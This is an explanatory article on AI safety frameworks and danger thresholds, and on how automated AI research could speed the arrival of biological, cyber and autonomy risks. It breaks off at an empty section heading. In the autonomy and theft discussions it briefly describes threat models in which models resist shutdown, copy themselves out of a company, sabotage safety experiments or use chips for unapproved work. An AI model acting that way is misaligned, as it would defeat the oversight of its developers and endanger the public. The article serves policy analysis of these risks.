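# How Automated AI Research Could Bring Biological, Cyber and Autonomy Danger Thresholds Closer

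## What are danger thresholds, and why is AI research among them?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish policies, known collectively as safety frameworks, that tie a model's safeguards to what it can do. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first in September 2023, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. OpenAI followed that December, and Google in May 2024. The frameworks were initially voluntary, and Anthropic (2026) still describes its own that way, but lawmakers have begun to take up the idea. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a companion document explaining how its practices align with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the Code of Practice under the EU AI Act. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do, offers a template framework that draws mainly on the EU code.

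In each framework, a company starts from a threat model, a step-by-step account of how some ability could lead to severe harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. From the threat model the company derives a danger threshold, the level of ability at which that harm becomes markedly more likely if nothing is done to prevent it. The company then uses evaluations to judge how near a given model is to the threshold. Nobody can test directly whether a model would help a terrorist succeed, so evaluations use substitutes, such as questions about laboratory work, simulated networks to break into, or long programming jobs to finish unaided. Safeguards are the measures a company takes to keep the ability from leading to harm. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that training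 produces and that a thief could run elsewhere. Others limit what users, or the model itself, can do, through trained refusals, filters, monitoring, and checks on who gets access.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers the models of its laboratory Google DeepMind, also sets an "alert threshold" a little below each of its main thresholds. The gap is a safety buffer in case a model crosses the main threshold before the next full assessment.

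OpenAI has two danger thresholds, High and Critical, in each domain it tracks. In April 2025 it judged that its models o3 and o4-mini fell short of High in all of them. In July it released ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and run code. In the accompanying safety report, *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI said it had "decided to treat" the launch as High in biology and chemistry, which activated the safeguards for that level. People at the company judge whether a model has crossed a threshold after looking at test results and expert opinion, and two careful people could reach different conclusions.

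Companies also differ in how firmly they commit to act once they have made the judgment. OpenAI commits to not deploying a model at High until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and at Critical it also requires safeguards during development. Google allows deployment when an internal governance body finds the remaining risk acceptable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, in effect since July 8, lists two sets of measures for each threshold. Anthropic plans to take the first set whatever its rivals do. The second set is more ambitious, and Anthropic recommends it to the whole industry but says it cannot commit to it alone.

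### Biology, cyber and autonomy

Biological thresholds mostly depend on whom a model helps and what it helps them make. OpenAI's High level describes a model that gives "novices", people with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, compared with what they could do using the tools of 2021. Anthropic has a similar threshold for people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree, and a higher one for novel weapons. To meet the higher threshold, the model must be able to replace one of the few hundred or so world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit, and the weapon must be able to cause an event on the scale of COVID-19 or worse.

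OpenAI's Critical level for cyber covers a model that, given tools, can find and exploit unknown flaws "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention". A model also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. On September 1, 2026, OpenAI concluded that its Astra model had reached this level, the first model to do so, according to *Path to Astra*. Google's only cyber threshold is vaguer. A model reaches it by giving enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic's table of thresholds has no row for cyberattack.

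Autonomy thresholds concern AI that can act, persist or copy itself without human direction or against human control, and they are the least settled of the three. OpenAI uses the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for a model that can keep itself running, copy itself, resist shutdown and obtain the money or computing power it needs to grow, committing crimes along the way that add up to severe harm. OpenAI lists this as a research category because it is still working out the threat, and has set no High or Critical level for it. Google has a lower-tier threshold for a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation that Google cannot rule out its "significantly undermining human control". Anthropic's first policy included a threshold for self-replication. In October 2024, Anthropic downgraded it to a checkpoint for further testing, having decided that the ability, at the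 level it had first considered, did not call for stronger protections. Anthropic's present threshold covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have broad access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely.

### The AI research thresholds now in force

These documents came to include AI research partly through their coverage of autonomy. In April 2025, OpenAI split up its "model autonomy" category. AI self-improvement became a tracked category alongside biology and cyber, and the other parts became research categories. Anthropic added its AI research threshold in the same revision that demoted self-replication. The companies include AI research mainly because speeding it up could also speed up the other threats.

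All three companies now have one test of what AI can do and one of how fast AI is progressing.

| Framework | Test of ability | Test of pace |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models could fully replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers, at a competitive cost (within a factor of five) | AI progress at double the rate expected without significant AI help, and double the fastest sustained rate seen without it, plausibly because of automation |
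| Google, version 3.1 | "Automation level 1": AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI capabilities, at roughly comparable cost | "Acceleration level 1": use of the model has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates |
| OpenAI, version 2, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent | A generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, kept up for several months |
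| OpenAI, version 2, High | The equivalent of giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | None |

Anthropic sets one threshold for AI research, which a model can reach through either acceleration or automation. Google treats the two as separate levels and recommends tighter security for automation. At OpenAI, either is enough to reach the Critical level.

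Anthropic's pace test is the most carefully worded, and the details matter for everything that depends on it. Let *r* be the rate of AI progress that Anthropic observes or expects. Let *b* be the baseline rate, the one it would expect without significant AI contributions to research, and let *h* be the fastest rate it has seen over at least three model generations without such contributions. The test needs

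*r* ≥ 2*b* and *r* ≥ 2*h*.

It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or chips, accounts for much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

The ratio *r*/*b* is the multiplier, the pace of progress with AI's help divided by the pace without it. A multiplier of two would meet the first inequality but could still fail the second. Suppose chips and money ran short, so that progress without AI would have dropped to half its old pace, and AI tools exactly made up the difference. The multiplier would be two, but *r* would equal *h*, so the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic made this explicit in July 2026, reasoning that if the overall pace is flat or falling, the trend may simply continue, whereas the threshold is meant to detect the start of "dramatic recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems build better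 successors at an increasing pace. That aim is coherent, but it means AI could halve the time needed for a given amount of general progress, compared with a world without AI, and still not cross Anthropic's threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

Google gives no number for "substantially accelerating", so deciding whether a model has reached its acceleration level takes judgment. Google can sensibly consider how much its own work has sped up, alongside formal evaluations, because it does not expect anyone to put significantly more effort than it does into using its models for AI research. With a biological threshold, a developer has to worry that outsiders will work harder than its own testers did to draw out a dangerous ability.

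OpenAI's High level measures researcher uplift, which is how much more a researcher gets done with AI. This differs from the multiplier, because a researcher with an AI assistant may still spend the week waiting for chips to finish an experiment. Anthropic likewise notes in a footnote that doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. OpenAI's Critical level does measure the pace of progress. The framework's example treats the step between its models o1 and o3 as one generation and gives "just 4 weeks" as the sped-up time, which implies about 20 weeks at the 2024 rate. The comparison year stays fixed, and OpenAI does not say how to separate the model's contribution from that of the chips and staff it has added since.

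A LessWrong post of May 2026, *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, argues that this test triggers too late, after roughly three years' worth of progress, and contrasts it with Anthropic's factor of two. The three-year figure depends on how one reads "several months". At five times the old pace, seven months would give about 35 months of progress, while three months would give only 15. The post's other objection seems harder to answer. OpenAI has not defined a generational improvement or how to compare one release with another, so two people could look at the same year of releases and disagree about whether the line had been crossed. OpenAI calls the pace test a lagging indicator and intends the superhuman research agent to be the leading one, which should move first, but it has not said what would count as superhuman either.

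OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, classes GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement. Astra is the first model at that level that OpenAI has released outside the company. The card also gives ratings of Critical for cyber and High for biology and chemistry. The blogger thezvi quotes all these ratings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The smaller GPT-6.2 Sol did not reach High for self-improvement.

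OpenAI may change its wording. In August 2026, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it would "evolve" the framework to cover training as well as deployment and to fit more capable models. It had apparently not published a third version by early December, and the GPT-6.2 ratings use the High and Critical levels of version 2.

Other companies differ on whether to set a threshold for AI research. Amazon's February 2025 framework had one for AI that could replace human researchers and fully automate the development of frontier models. Meta's framework from the same month covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons but had no threshold for AI research.

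### Units for the rate of progress

"Double the rate of progress" means nothing without a unit, and AI progress has no natural one. Three are in common use.

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms. If a new method reaches the same result with a third of the computation, a model trained with it counts as having three times the effective compute of one trained the old way on the same chips. These gains multiply, so in Anthropic's example of a year in which training compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress would fit two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). On the same illustrative baseline, OpenAI's factor of five would produce a gain of 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold, if it lasted a whole year, and 243-fold if it lasted six months.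 OpenAI does not express its test in this unit, so the comparison gives only a rough sense of how far apart the two numbers are. The algorithmic part of effective compute is less reliable, because the saving from a new method can differ with the size of the model and the task used to measure it.

METR's time horizon is a measure closer to everyday work. METR collects tasks, most of them in software, and times skilled people on them. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve for how the model's success rate falls as the tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve falls to 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of two hours therefore succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes. The same model's 80% horizon is shorter. Time horizons have tended to grow exponentially, so their doubling time is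 a natural measure of the pace of progress. If horizons had been doubling every six months, twice that pace would mean doubling every three months. The LessWrong post proposes replacing OpenAI's test with this measure and having companies halt when the 50% horizon passes two months. That test would be much less vague, but someone would first have to assemble tasks that take people months and find out how long people need for them.

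The Epoch Capabilities Index comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Epoch takes scores from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, and fits a statistical model that gives each benchmark a difficulty and each AI model an ability. An AI model's index score is the ability that best accounts for its benchmark scores. This puts models tested on different benchmarks on one scale, which can keep rising after the strongest models have reached the maximum score on any single benchmark. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. The points have no meaning outside the index, so the pace of progress is expressed as points gained per year. If that figure doubles, progress has doubled only if ten points represent as much improvement at the top of the scale as lower down.

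On November 30, 2026, OpenAI proposed that the whole industry adopt shared capability thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how accurately a model predicts the next piece of text, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* calls perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and proposes that moving beyond the first threshold depend on whether developers can still monitor what their models are doing. Because perplexity would serve as a measure of general ability, a threshold based on it could take effect before anyone had shown that a model was dangerous in biology, in cyber or in acting on its own.

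## How would faster AI research bring other dangers closer?

Developers and outside researchers track AI research ability largely because it could increase other dangers. Anthropic warns that AI research alone could speed up AI until all the other threats in its policy "develop very quickly". Its threshold covers any field where fast research could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons development. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research, because models are probably strongest there and their ability is easier to assess. Google describes AI research ability as a possible "cross-cutting risk factor" that could make harm more likely both from misuse and from models that act against their developers' intentions. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for companies whose models are not yet among the most capable, treats automated AI research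 as hazardous because it could advance AI, "including AI with hazardous capabilities", faster than safety work can follow.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), written after a two-day workshop with 20 participants, separates two worries that people often raise together. One is about oversight. If AI agents do most of a company's research, they could sabotage safety experiments or use the company's chips for unapproved work, even if AI progresses no faster than before. The other is about speed, and only this one involves the danger thresholds moving closer. If AI improves rapidly, governments may not notice a new ability in weapons development or cyberattack in time to respond.

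Chan, Winter and colleagues, including Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, give the most recent full statement of this argument in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026). They define an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They think it could bring forward biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, and leave less time to prevent them.

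### The premises

Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. AI systems do, or soon will do, enough AI research to raise the rate of AI progress well above the baseline rate.
2. The extra progress extends to the abilities that the biological, cyber and autonomy thresholds measure.
3. Safeguards and government responses do not speed up by as much.
4. Severe harm becomes more likely when a model crosses a danger threshold before the safeguards for it are ready.

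If all four premises hold, AI research ability adds to the danger in other domains even if nobody uses it to hurt anyone directly, and a developer has reason to track it separately. Few people would dispute the fourth premise, which is close to how companies define a danger threshold, but each of the other three could be false.

Faster progress in AI research might not spread to other abilities. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that matter elsewhere. In their model, progress can speed up in the narrow abilities but not in the broad ones, and they think this is the more likely outcome in the near term. AI could then become very good at making training cheaper while its ability to guide laboratory work improved at the old pace.

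If safeguards, laws and dangerous abilities all developed twice as fast, dangers would arrive sooner, but safeguards would not fall further behind them. Clymer and colleagues instead expect "adaptation lag", partly because most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. Automated research could shorten some of that work too, but Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suspect that safety research may be harder to accelerate than other AI research because improvements in safety are harder to measure.

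### Three routes to a threshold

Faster AI research can bring a threshold closer for the developer, for whoever obtains its model, and for actors who have neither.

Faster AI research would bring other dangers closer most directly by helping a developer build more capable models sooner. A company can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it has one, and that model then helps to produce its successor. Chan and colleagues contrast this with hardware, where each improvement has to wait for factories and data centres that take years to build. Faster research could also strengthen existing models through better prompts and tools and further training, so a model that was below a danger threshold at release could cross it later without another large training run.

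Progress driven mainly by software could also intensify competition between companies. Tom Davidson discusses this problem in *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025), a self-described rough note from the research organisation Forethought. Companies now have to wait for new chips, or for the money to buy them, which slows a race down. Each company can also see roughly how many chips its rivals have, so it can rule out that one of them is secretly far ahead. If progress came mainly from software, both of these checks on racing would weaken, and companies might cut corners for fear that a rival had made a breakthrough they could not see.

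The second route is theft. Someone who steals a model that can do AI research gets its current abilities and can also use it to develop further ones. Google warns that such a model could help a hostile group reach "yet more powerful models and other critical capabilities". Clymer and colleagues point out that the thief would no longer need to recruit talented researchers. They also consider a model that copies itself out of the company and keeps improving, becoming extremely dangerous only after months or years.

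For this reason, Google and METR recommend stronger security for a model that can do AI research than for one that helps people make biological weapons. Google uses a security scale from the research organisation RAND, where higher levels protect against more capable attackers. It recommends level 2+ for its biological and cyber thresholds, level 3 for AI research acceleration and level 4 for full automation. In METR's template, a model that assists with chemical or biological weapons needs protection from most cybercriminals and insiders, while one that automates AI research needs protection from the top-priority operations of state hackers.

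A thief would still need chips, which considerably limits the danger from theft. Google's warning about full automation concerns an actor "with adequate computational resources". Google also expects acceleration to come from models built into a company's working systems, and a thief who stole the weights would not get those systems. Clymer and colleagues define a threshold at which AI agents could reach catastrophic abilities quickly, for example within a year, with "little compute" and help from only a handful of people with generic technical skills. They define "little compute" as less than 100 times what the leading developers use for training. Only a very large company or a state could supply compute near the top of that range, so a model could cross this threshold without being much use to a criminal gang. Clymer and colleagues also say the threshold may never be crossed.

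Developers can also give outsiders research ability deliberately, by publishing a model's weights or selling access to it. Published weights give outsiders about as much freedom as stolen ones, and the developer cannot take them back. Customers who buy access have less freedom, because the developer can monitor and restrict what they do. Since OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, outsiders have been able to get some of this ability without stealing a model.

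The third route is through better algorithms, which make a given level of ability cheaper to reach. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training: more actors can afford a given level of performance (the "access effect"), and each actor gets better performance for the same money (the "performance effect"). Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In the paper's model, the biggest spenders find a new ability first, mid-sized companies follow, and eventually individuals can afford it. The biggest spenders keep their lead throughout, but that does little to reduce the danger once others reach a fixed threshold, because a weapon made with an older model is just as lethal.

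Faster research would shorten the time a group needs to reach a danger threshold. Suppose reaching a threshold takes 100 times as much computation as a group can buy. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the group needs about 4.2 years, ignoring any fall in chip prices. If they become 27 times as efficient each year, which equals three years of progress at the slower rate, it needs about 1.4 years.

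This assumes that the group learns about the better algorithms, which it may not. Pilz and colleagues say that leading developers have largely stopped publishing their methods, which now spread mainly when employees change companies. They also note in passing that automated research might at first widen the leaders' advantage, because only the leaders would have it. Small groups may also gain less from each advance. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency in the main phase of training has improved 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year for small ones. At 1.5-fold a year, closing a hundredfold gap takes more than 11 years. And some dangerous abilities may need little computation to begin with. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used for GPT-3, a language model from the same year.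 Pilz and colleagues worry that similar tools could help with biological weapons.

### How much sooner thresholds would arrive

Let *D* be the distance from today's models to a threshold, *b* the baseline rate of progress and *m* the multiplier. If the rate stays constant, the time to the threshold is

*t* = *D* / (*m* × *b*).

We can measure the distance to a threshold in baseline years. One baseline year is the progress that would take a year without significant help from AI, so *b* is 1. A threshold three baseline years away arrives in three years if *m* is 1 and in 18 months if *m* is 2. A constant multiplier of 2 halves the wait for every threshold and the gaps between thresholds. If experts put a threshold between two and six years away at the baseline rate, a multiplier of 2 changes the range to one to three years. The earliest plausible date moves from two years away to one, which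 is the important change for anyone building safeguards.

The multiplier may also grow as models improve. Suppose that it starts at 1 and doubles every year, so that after *t* years it is 2^*t*. The progress made by time *T* is the area under that curve, (2^*T* − 1)/ln 2 baseline years. Setting this equal to *n* gives the arrival time of a threshold *n* baseline years away:

*T* = log₂(1 + *n* ln 2).

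The table applies this to four thresholds spaced one baseline year apart. All figures are in months.

| Threshold | Arrival with no speed-up | Arrival with a constant multiplier of 2 | Arrival with a multiplier that doubles yearly | Gap before it in the doubling case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 9.1 | 9.1 |
| 2 | 24 | 12 | 15.1 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 36 | 18 | 19.5 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 48 | 24 | 23.0 | 3.5 |

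When the multiplier grows, early experience is a poor guide to later progress. A company that saw the first threshold arrive after 9.1 months instead of 12 might conclude that progress had sped up by about a third. It would then expect the fourth threshold after about 36 months, but the threshold would arrive more than a year before that.

By the end, the gaps between thresholds are about as short as a single training run, which Chan and colleagues put at three months or more. If the gaps shrank further, one new model could cross two thresholds at once. But the length of training runs may also slow progress. Chan and colleagues see possible ways around this, such as repeatedly improving the same model after its main training, but they do not know how much progress those methods would allow.

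Real thresholds are not evenly spaced, and nobody has a good estimate of how far away they are. OpenAI already rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical in cyber and High in biology, so those two thresholds have been reached. Faster research can still bring the higher biological thresholds and the autonomy thresholds closer.

### From researcher uplift to the multiplier

The formula uses the multiplier, but companies more often report researcher uplift, and the two can differ greatly. If AI makes researchers ten times as fast at 80% of their work and no faster at the rest, a job that used to take 100 hours now takes 28, with 8 hours for the assisted part and 20 for the unassisted part. Researchers therefore work about 3.6 times as fast overall. Even if AI did its 80% instantly, the other 20 hours would limit the gain to a factor of five.

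The rate of AI progress would rise by much less than a factor of 3.6, because research also needs chips for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries account for about a third of the cost of developing a frontier model. As a simplification, suppose that each input contributes to research in proportion to its share of spending. If researchers become 3.6 times as productive and everything else stays the same, total research effort rises by a factor of 3.6^(1/3), or about 1.5.

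Extra effort also has diminishing returns. In the standard economic model of research, new ideas arrive at the rate

*Ȧ* = *R*^*λ* × *A*^(1−*β*),

where *A* is the level of technology, *Ȧ* is how fast it improves and *R* is research effort. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses a model of this kind. If *λ* is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate one another, and doubling their effort less than doubles the rate of progress. A positive *β* means that ideas get harder to find as technology advances. A single increase in effort then produces a burst of faster growth that gradually fades unless effort keeps rising.

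Finally, algorithms are only one source of AI progress. In Anthropic's example year, algorithms and training compute each improve threefold, so each contributes half of the progress on a logarithmic scale, where equal multiplications count as equal steps. If algorithmic progress runs at 1.5 times its usual rate while compute grows as before, the multiplier on overall progress is 1.25, the average of 1.5 and 1.

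So a tenfold speed-up on most of the work yields a multiplier of about 1.25, before any reduction for duplicated effort. A threshold that was a year away would arrive in just over nine and a half months. These numbers are illustrative, and the multiplier may be too low. AI could help researchers choose better experiments and so get more from the same chips, and the old spending shares will no longer describe the work as AI takes over more of it. Still, a company that reports a fourfold uplift among its researchers has not shown that AI is progressing four times as fast, or even twice as fast.

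The same arithmetic shows how much software progress it would take to double the overall pace. In Anthropic's example, that means an 81-fold gain in effective compute in a year. If training compute still only triples, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 27, which is three ordinary years of algorithmic progress in one. In general, the speed-up needed in software is

2 + (log of yearly compute growth) / (log of yearly algorithmic growth).

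Doubling the overall pace of AI progress requires a larger software speedup when compute grows faster than algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency roughly threefold. At those rates, software progress would have to be 3.3 to 3.5 times as fast to double the overall pace.

### Davidson's threefold threshold

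Writing for Forethought, Davidson proposed a threshold based only on software, which a model crosses if it could make the company's software progress three times as fast as in 2020–23. If the compute needed to reach a given ability had been halving every 12 months, it would then halve every four. Three halvings in a year amount to an eightfold gain in effective compute from better algorithms, which Davidson compares to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in a year with no extra training compute.

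He gives several reasons for choosing three. To triple the pace of progress, AI would probably need to automate more than 75% of AI research tasks, so the models involved would already be extremely capable and perhaps close to posing extreme risks of their own. He also expects progress might become considerably faster soon after reaching three times its old pace. These reasons would support two and a half about as well, so they don't show that three is a natural boundary.

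Davidson wants companies to treat it as a warning sign if they make three years' worth of software progress in 18 months and AI is plausibly the cause. The long window guards against a lucky run of discoveries. If AI is very likely the cause, one year's worth in six months is enough. He recommends measuring the pace every two months. Companies would also test whether a new model can do many AI research tasks by itself, in case the speed-up comes too suddenly for these measurements to catch. If either sign appeared, they would pause development unless they had strong protections in place.

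In Anthropic's illustrative year, Davidson's threefold software threshold and Anthropic's doubling of overall progress describe the same event. They no longer match when compute growth changes. For example, if a chip shortage slowed overall progress, a company could reach Davidson's threshold without reaching Anthropic's.

In 2025, most forecasters thought acceleration on a larger scale was unlikely. In a pilot study described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), participants estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are skilled at forecasting in general, gave 8%. This question set a higher bar than Davidson's because it covered AI progress as a whole. If compute and algorithms contribute equally and compute grows as usual,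 software progress would have to be five times as fast to triple the overall pace.

### Money and chips speed up progress too

The time formula doesn't depend on where the extra speed comes from. If investors paid for enough chips to double the pace of AI progress, every danger threshold would arrive in half the time, just as it would if automated research doubled the pace. Yet no company treats raising money as a dangerous capability, which raises the question of why automated AI research should be treated as one.

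Other processes besides automated research also feed back on themselves, contrary to the usual reply. Cunningham and colleagues describe an economic loop in which better AI earns more revenue, the revenue buys more chips and data, and those produce better AI. Chan and colleagues mention an older loop, in which better chips run the software that engineers use to design better chips. Automated research differs from these loops only in degree. Economic loops are slower because data centres take years to build. And as AI takes over more of the research, each software advance speeds up a larger share of the work that leads to the next one.

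Cunningham and colleagues calculated how strong the research loop must be to keep accelerating with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They multiply three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product is greater than 1. The first is the return to research, meaning how much algorithms improve for a given growth in effort. They put it at about 1, because effort and algorithmic efficiency have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much ability responds to better algorithms, which they estimate at 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much each gain in ability adds to research effort. Given the other two estimates, this third quantity must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15. This means a model one index point better than its predecessor would have to raise research effort by about 15%.

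They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Engineers at Anthropic reported a fourfold uplift from AI in 2026, and the index had risen 16 points since the company's first coding agent appeared in February 2025. A fourfold gain over 16 points compounds at about 9% per point. The engineers probably overestimated their uplift, so the true rate is likely below 9%. By this estimate, the loop is not yet self-sustaining, although the group thinks it is getting stronger.

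Chan and colleagues are more worried about what would happen after full automation. They use central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the return to research. If the return stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half. If it were exactly 1, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, progress would continue at a constant rate. The dispute therefore depends on a fairly small difference in a number that researchers can estimate only roughly from historical data. Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that acceleration might be impossible if experiments need proportionally more compute as models grow.

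A feedback loop could also run for a while and then stall. Cunningham and colleagues consider a case in which AI improves only some of the algorithms used in training. If those account for half of the computation, making them infinitely efficient would only double overall efficiency. When algorithms normally triple in efficiency each year, a one-time doubling equals seven or eight months of ordinary algorithmic progress. That could be enough to cross a nearby threshold early, even without a lasting explosion.

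A better reason to single out AI research is that faster software progress is hard to see. Governments and rival companies can count data centres and follow investment, but a company could find a much better training method without any outsider knowing. This supports tracking automated research separately even if its feedback loop turns out to be weak.

Acceleration from sources other than AI also matters. If more staff or chips doubled the pace of progress, Anthropic's AI research threshold would remain uncrossed, but the danger thresholds would arrive just as early as if AI had caused the doubling. A team building safeguards against biological misuse would still have half as long to finish. Davidson would have companies pause, at least temporarily, whenever they saw software progress double, while they worked out the cause. He thinks many of the same protections might be necessary even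 if AI turned out not to be responsible.

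## How much has AI sped up AI progress so far?

By October 2026, Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, and AI accounted for most of the increase, according to METR's investigation of the company. That estimate covers only Anthropic. Most other published figures measure something easier to count, such as lines of code, the number of agents running or the share of tasks that AI leads. These could all rise a lot while the pace of progress barely changed.

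Outsiders depend on the companies for nearly all of this evidence. In January 2026, *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, called the existing evidence insufficient for measuring or forecasting automated AI research and criticised "patchy, voluntary releases of information". Anthropic and OpenAI have released much more since then, but they still choose what to publish.

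### Code, agents and experiments

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, argues that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and gives internal company figures instead. Claude now writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merges into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Cunningham and colleagues cite a companion figure showing that lines merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. If people still write a fifth of this larger total, each engineer writes about 1.6 times as many lines as in 2024, so Claude's code has apparently added to human code rather than replaced it.

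The figures are hard to interpret because nobody outside Anthropic knows what the extra code is for. Thomas Kwa of METR tried to infer researcher uplift from the eightfold figure, using assumptions that some of his colleagues reject. The discussion of his post includes a limiting case in which a researcher spends half her time on code, and each result needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work. If coding became instant, she could produce at most twice as many results, and so at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise therefore means that AI has also sped up the other half of engineers' work, or that they now use much more code per result, in which case the extra code is weak evidence of faster progress.

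OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reports that the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday by mid-August, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent running. Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than people worked. The median researcher, ranked by agent use, was using over $600 of computation a day at OpenAI's customer prices. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, noticed that most of the rise in agent use came after late July, and guessed that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

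An hour of an agent's time may be worth much more or much less than an hour of a person's, so the ratio of 3.1 does not mean that OpenAI has effectively quadrupled its staff. The number of experiments per active experimenter, which reached a record in August, is a closer measure of research output. But OpenAI's supply of chips also grew significantly, which would have allowed more experiments anyway. OpenAI expects the overall pace of progress to rise by less than these figures.

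### How much of the research AI does

OpenAI also said it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its evidence comes from researchers' real requests to agents. Success rates generally rose between January and July, as judged by an AI classifier on the tasks whose outcome it could determine. But people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the agents wrote.

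Anthropic measures something similar with its R&D Automation Index, which uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). As Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains, at AL3 AI does large parts of a task under close direction, and at AL4 it "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none had reached AL5.

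*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the levels. Anthropic's models therefore graded their own contribution, and no outsider appears to have checked the grades.

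Even with perfect grading, the jump from 1% to 26% would exaggerate how much Claude improved. A task counts only when it moves from AL3 to AL4, so a modest improvement in Claude could add many tasks at once. The effect on researchers' time may also be small. If the work that Claude leads once took 26% of their time and now takes none, they can do about 1.35 times as much as before (1/0.74). Any larger gain has to come from the work that people and Claude still share.

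The index also does not measure the quality of the research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on questions from two unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they suggest that agents' research judgement still lags behind their engineering. Results from Anthropic and OpenAI are also mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that recent models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours on an optimisation problem, where a program can score each attempt, but often fail at complex debugging. When Anthropic compared Claude's research decisions with those of its researchers, Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models released in 2025.

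Companies have also asked their staff how much AI helps. The answers are estimates of researcher uplift, so they should be closer to the multiplier than counts of code are, but people are poor judges of their own uplift. A 2025 study of experienced open-source developers, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, found that AI made them less productive. Anthropic used a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) replied that the results provided little evidence about overall risk because of the sample size, the framing and earlier research showing that such answers are badly calibrated. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that progress could accelerate substantially before full automation.

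By October, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The estimate came from informal Slack polls and interviews, and was double what staff had reported a few months earlier for Claude Mythos 5.

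### The pace itself

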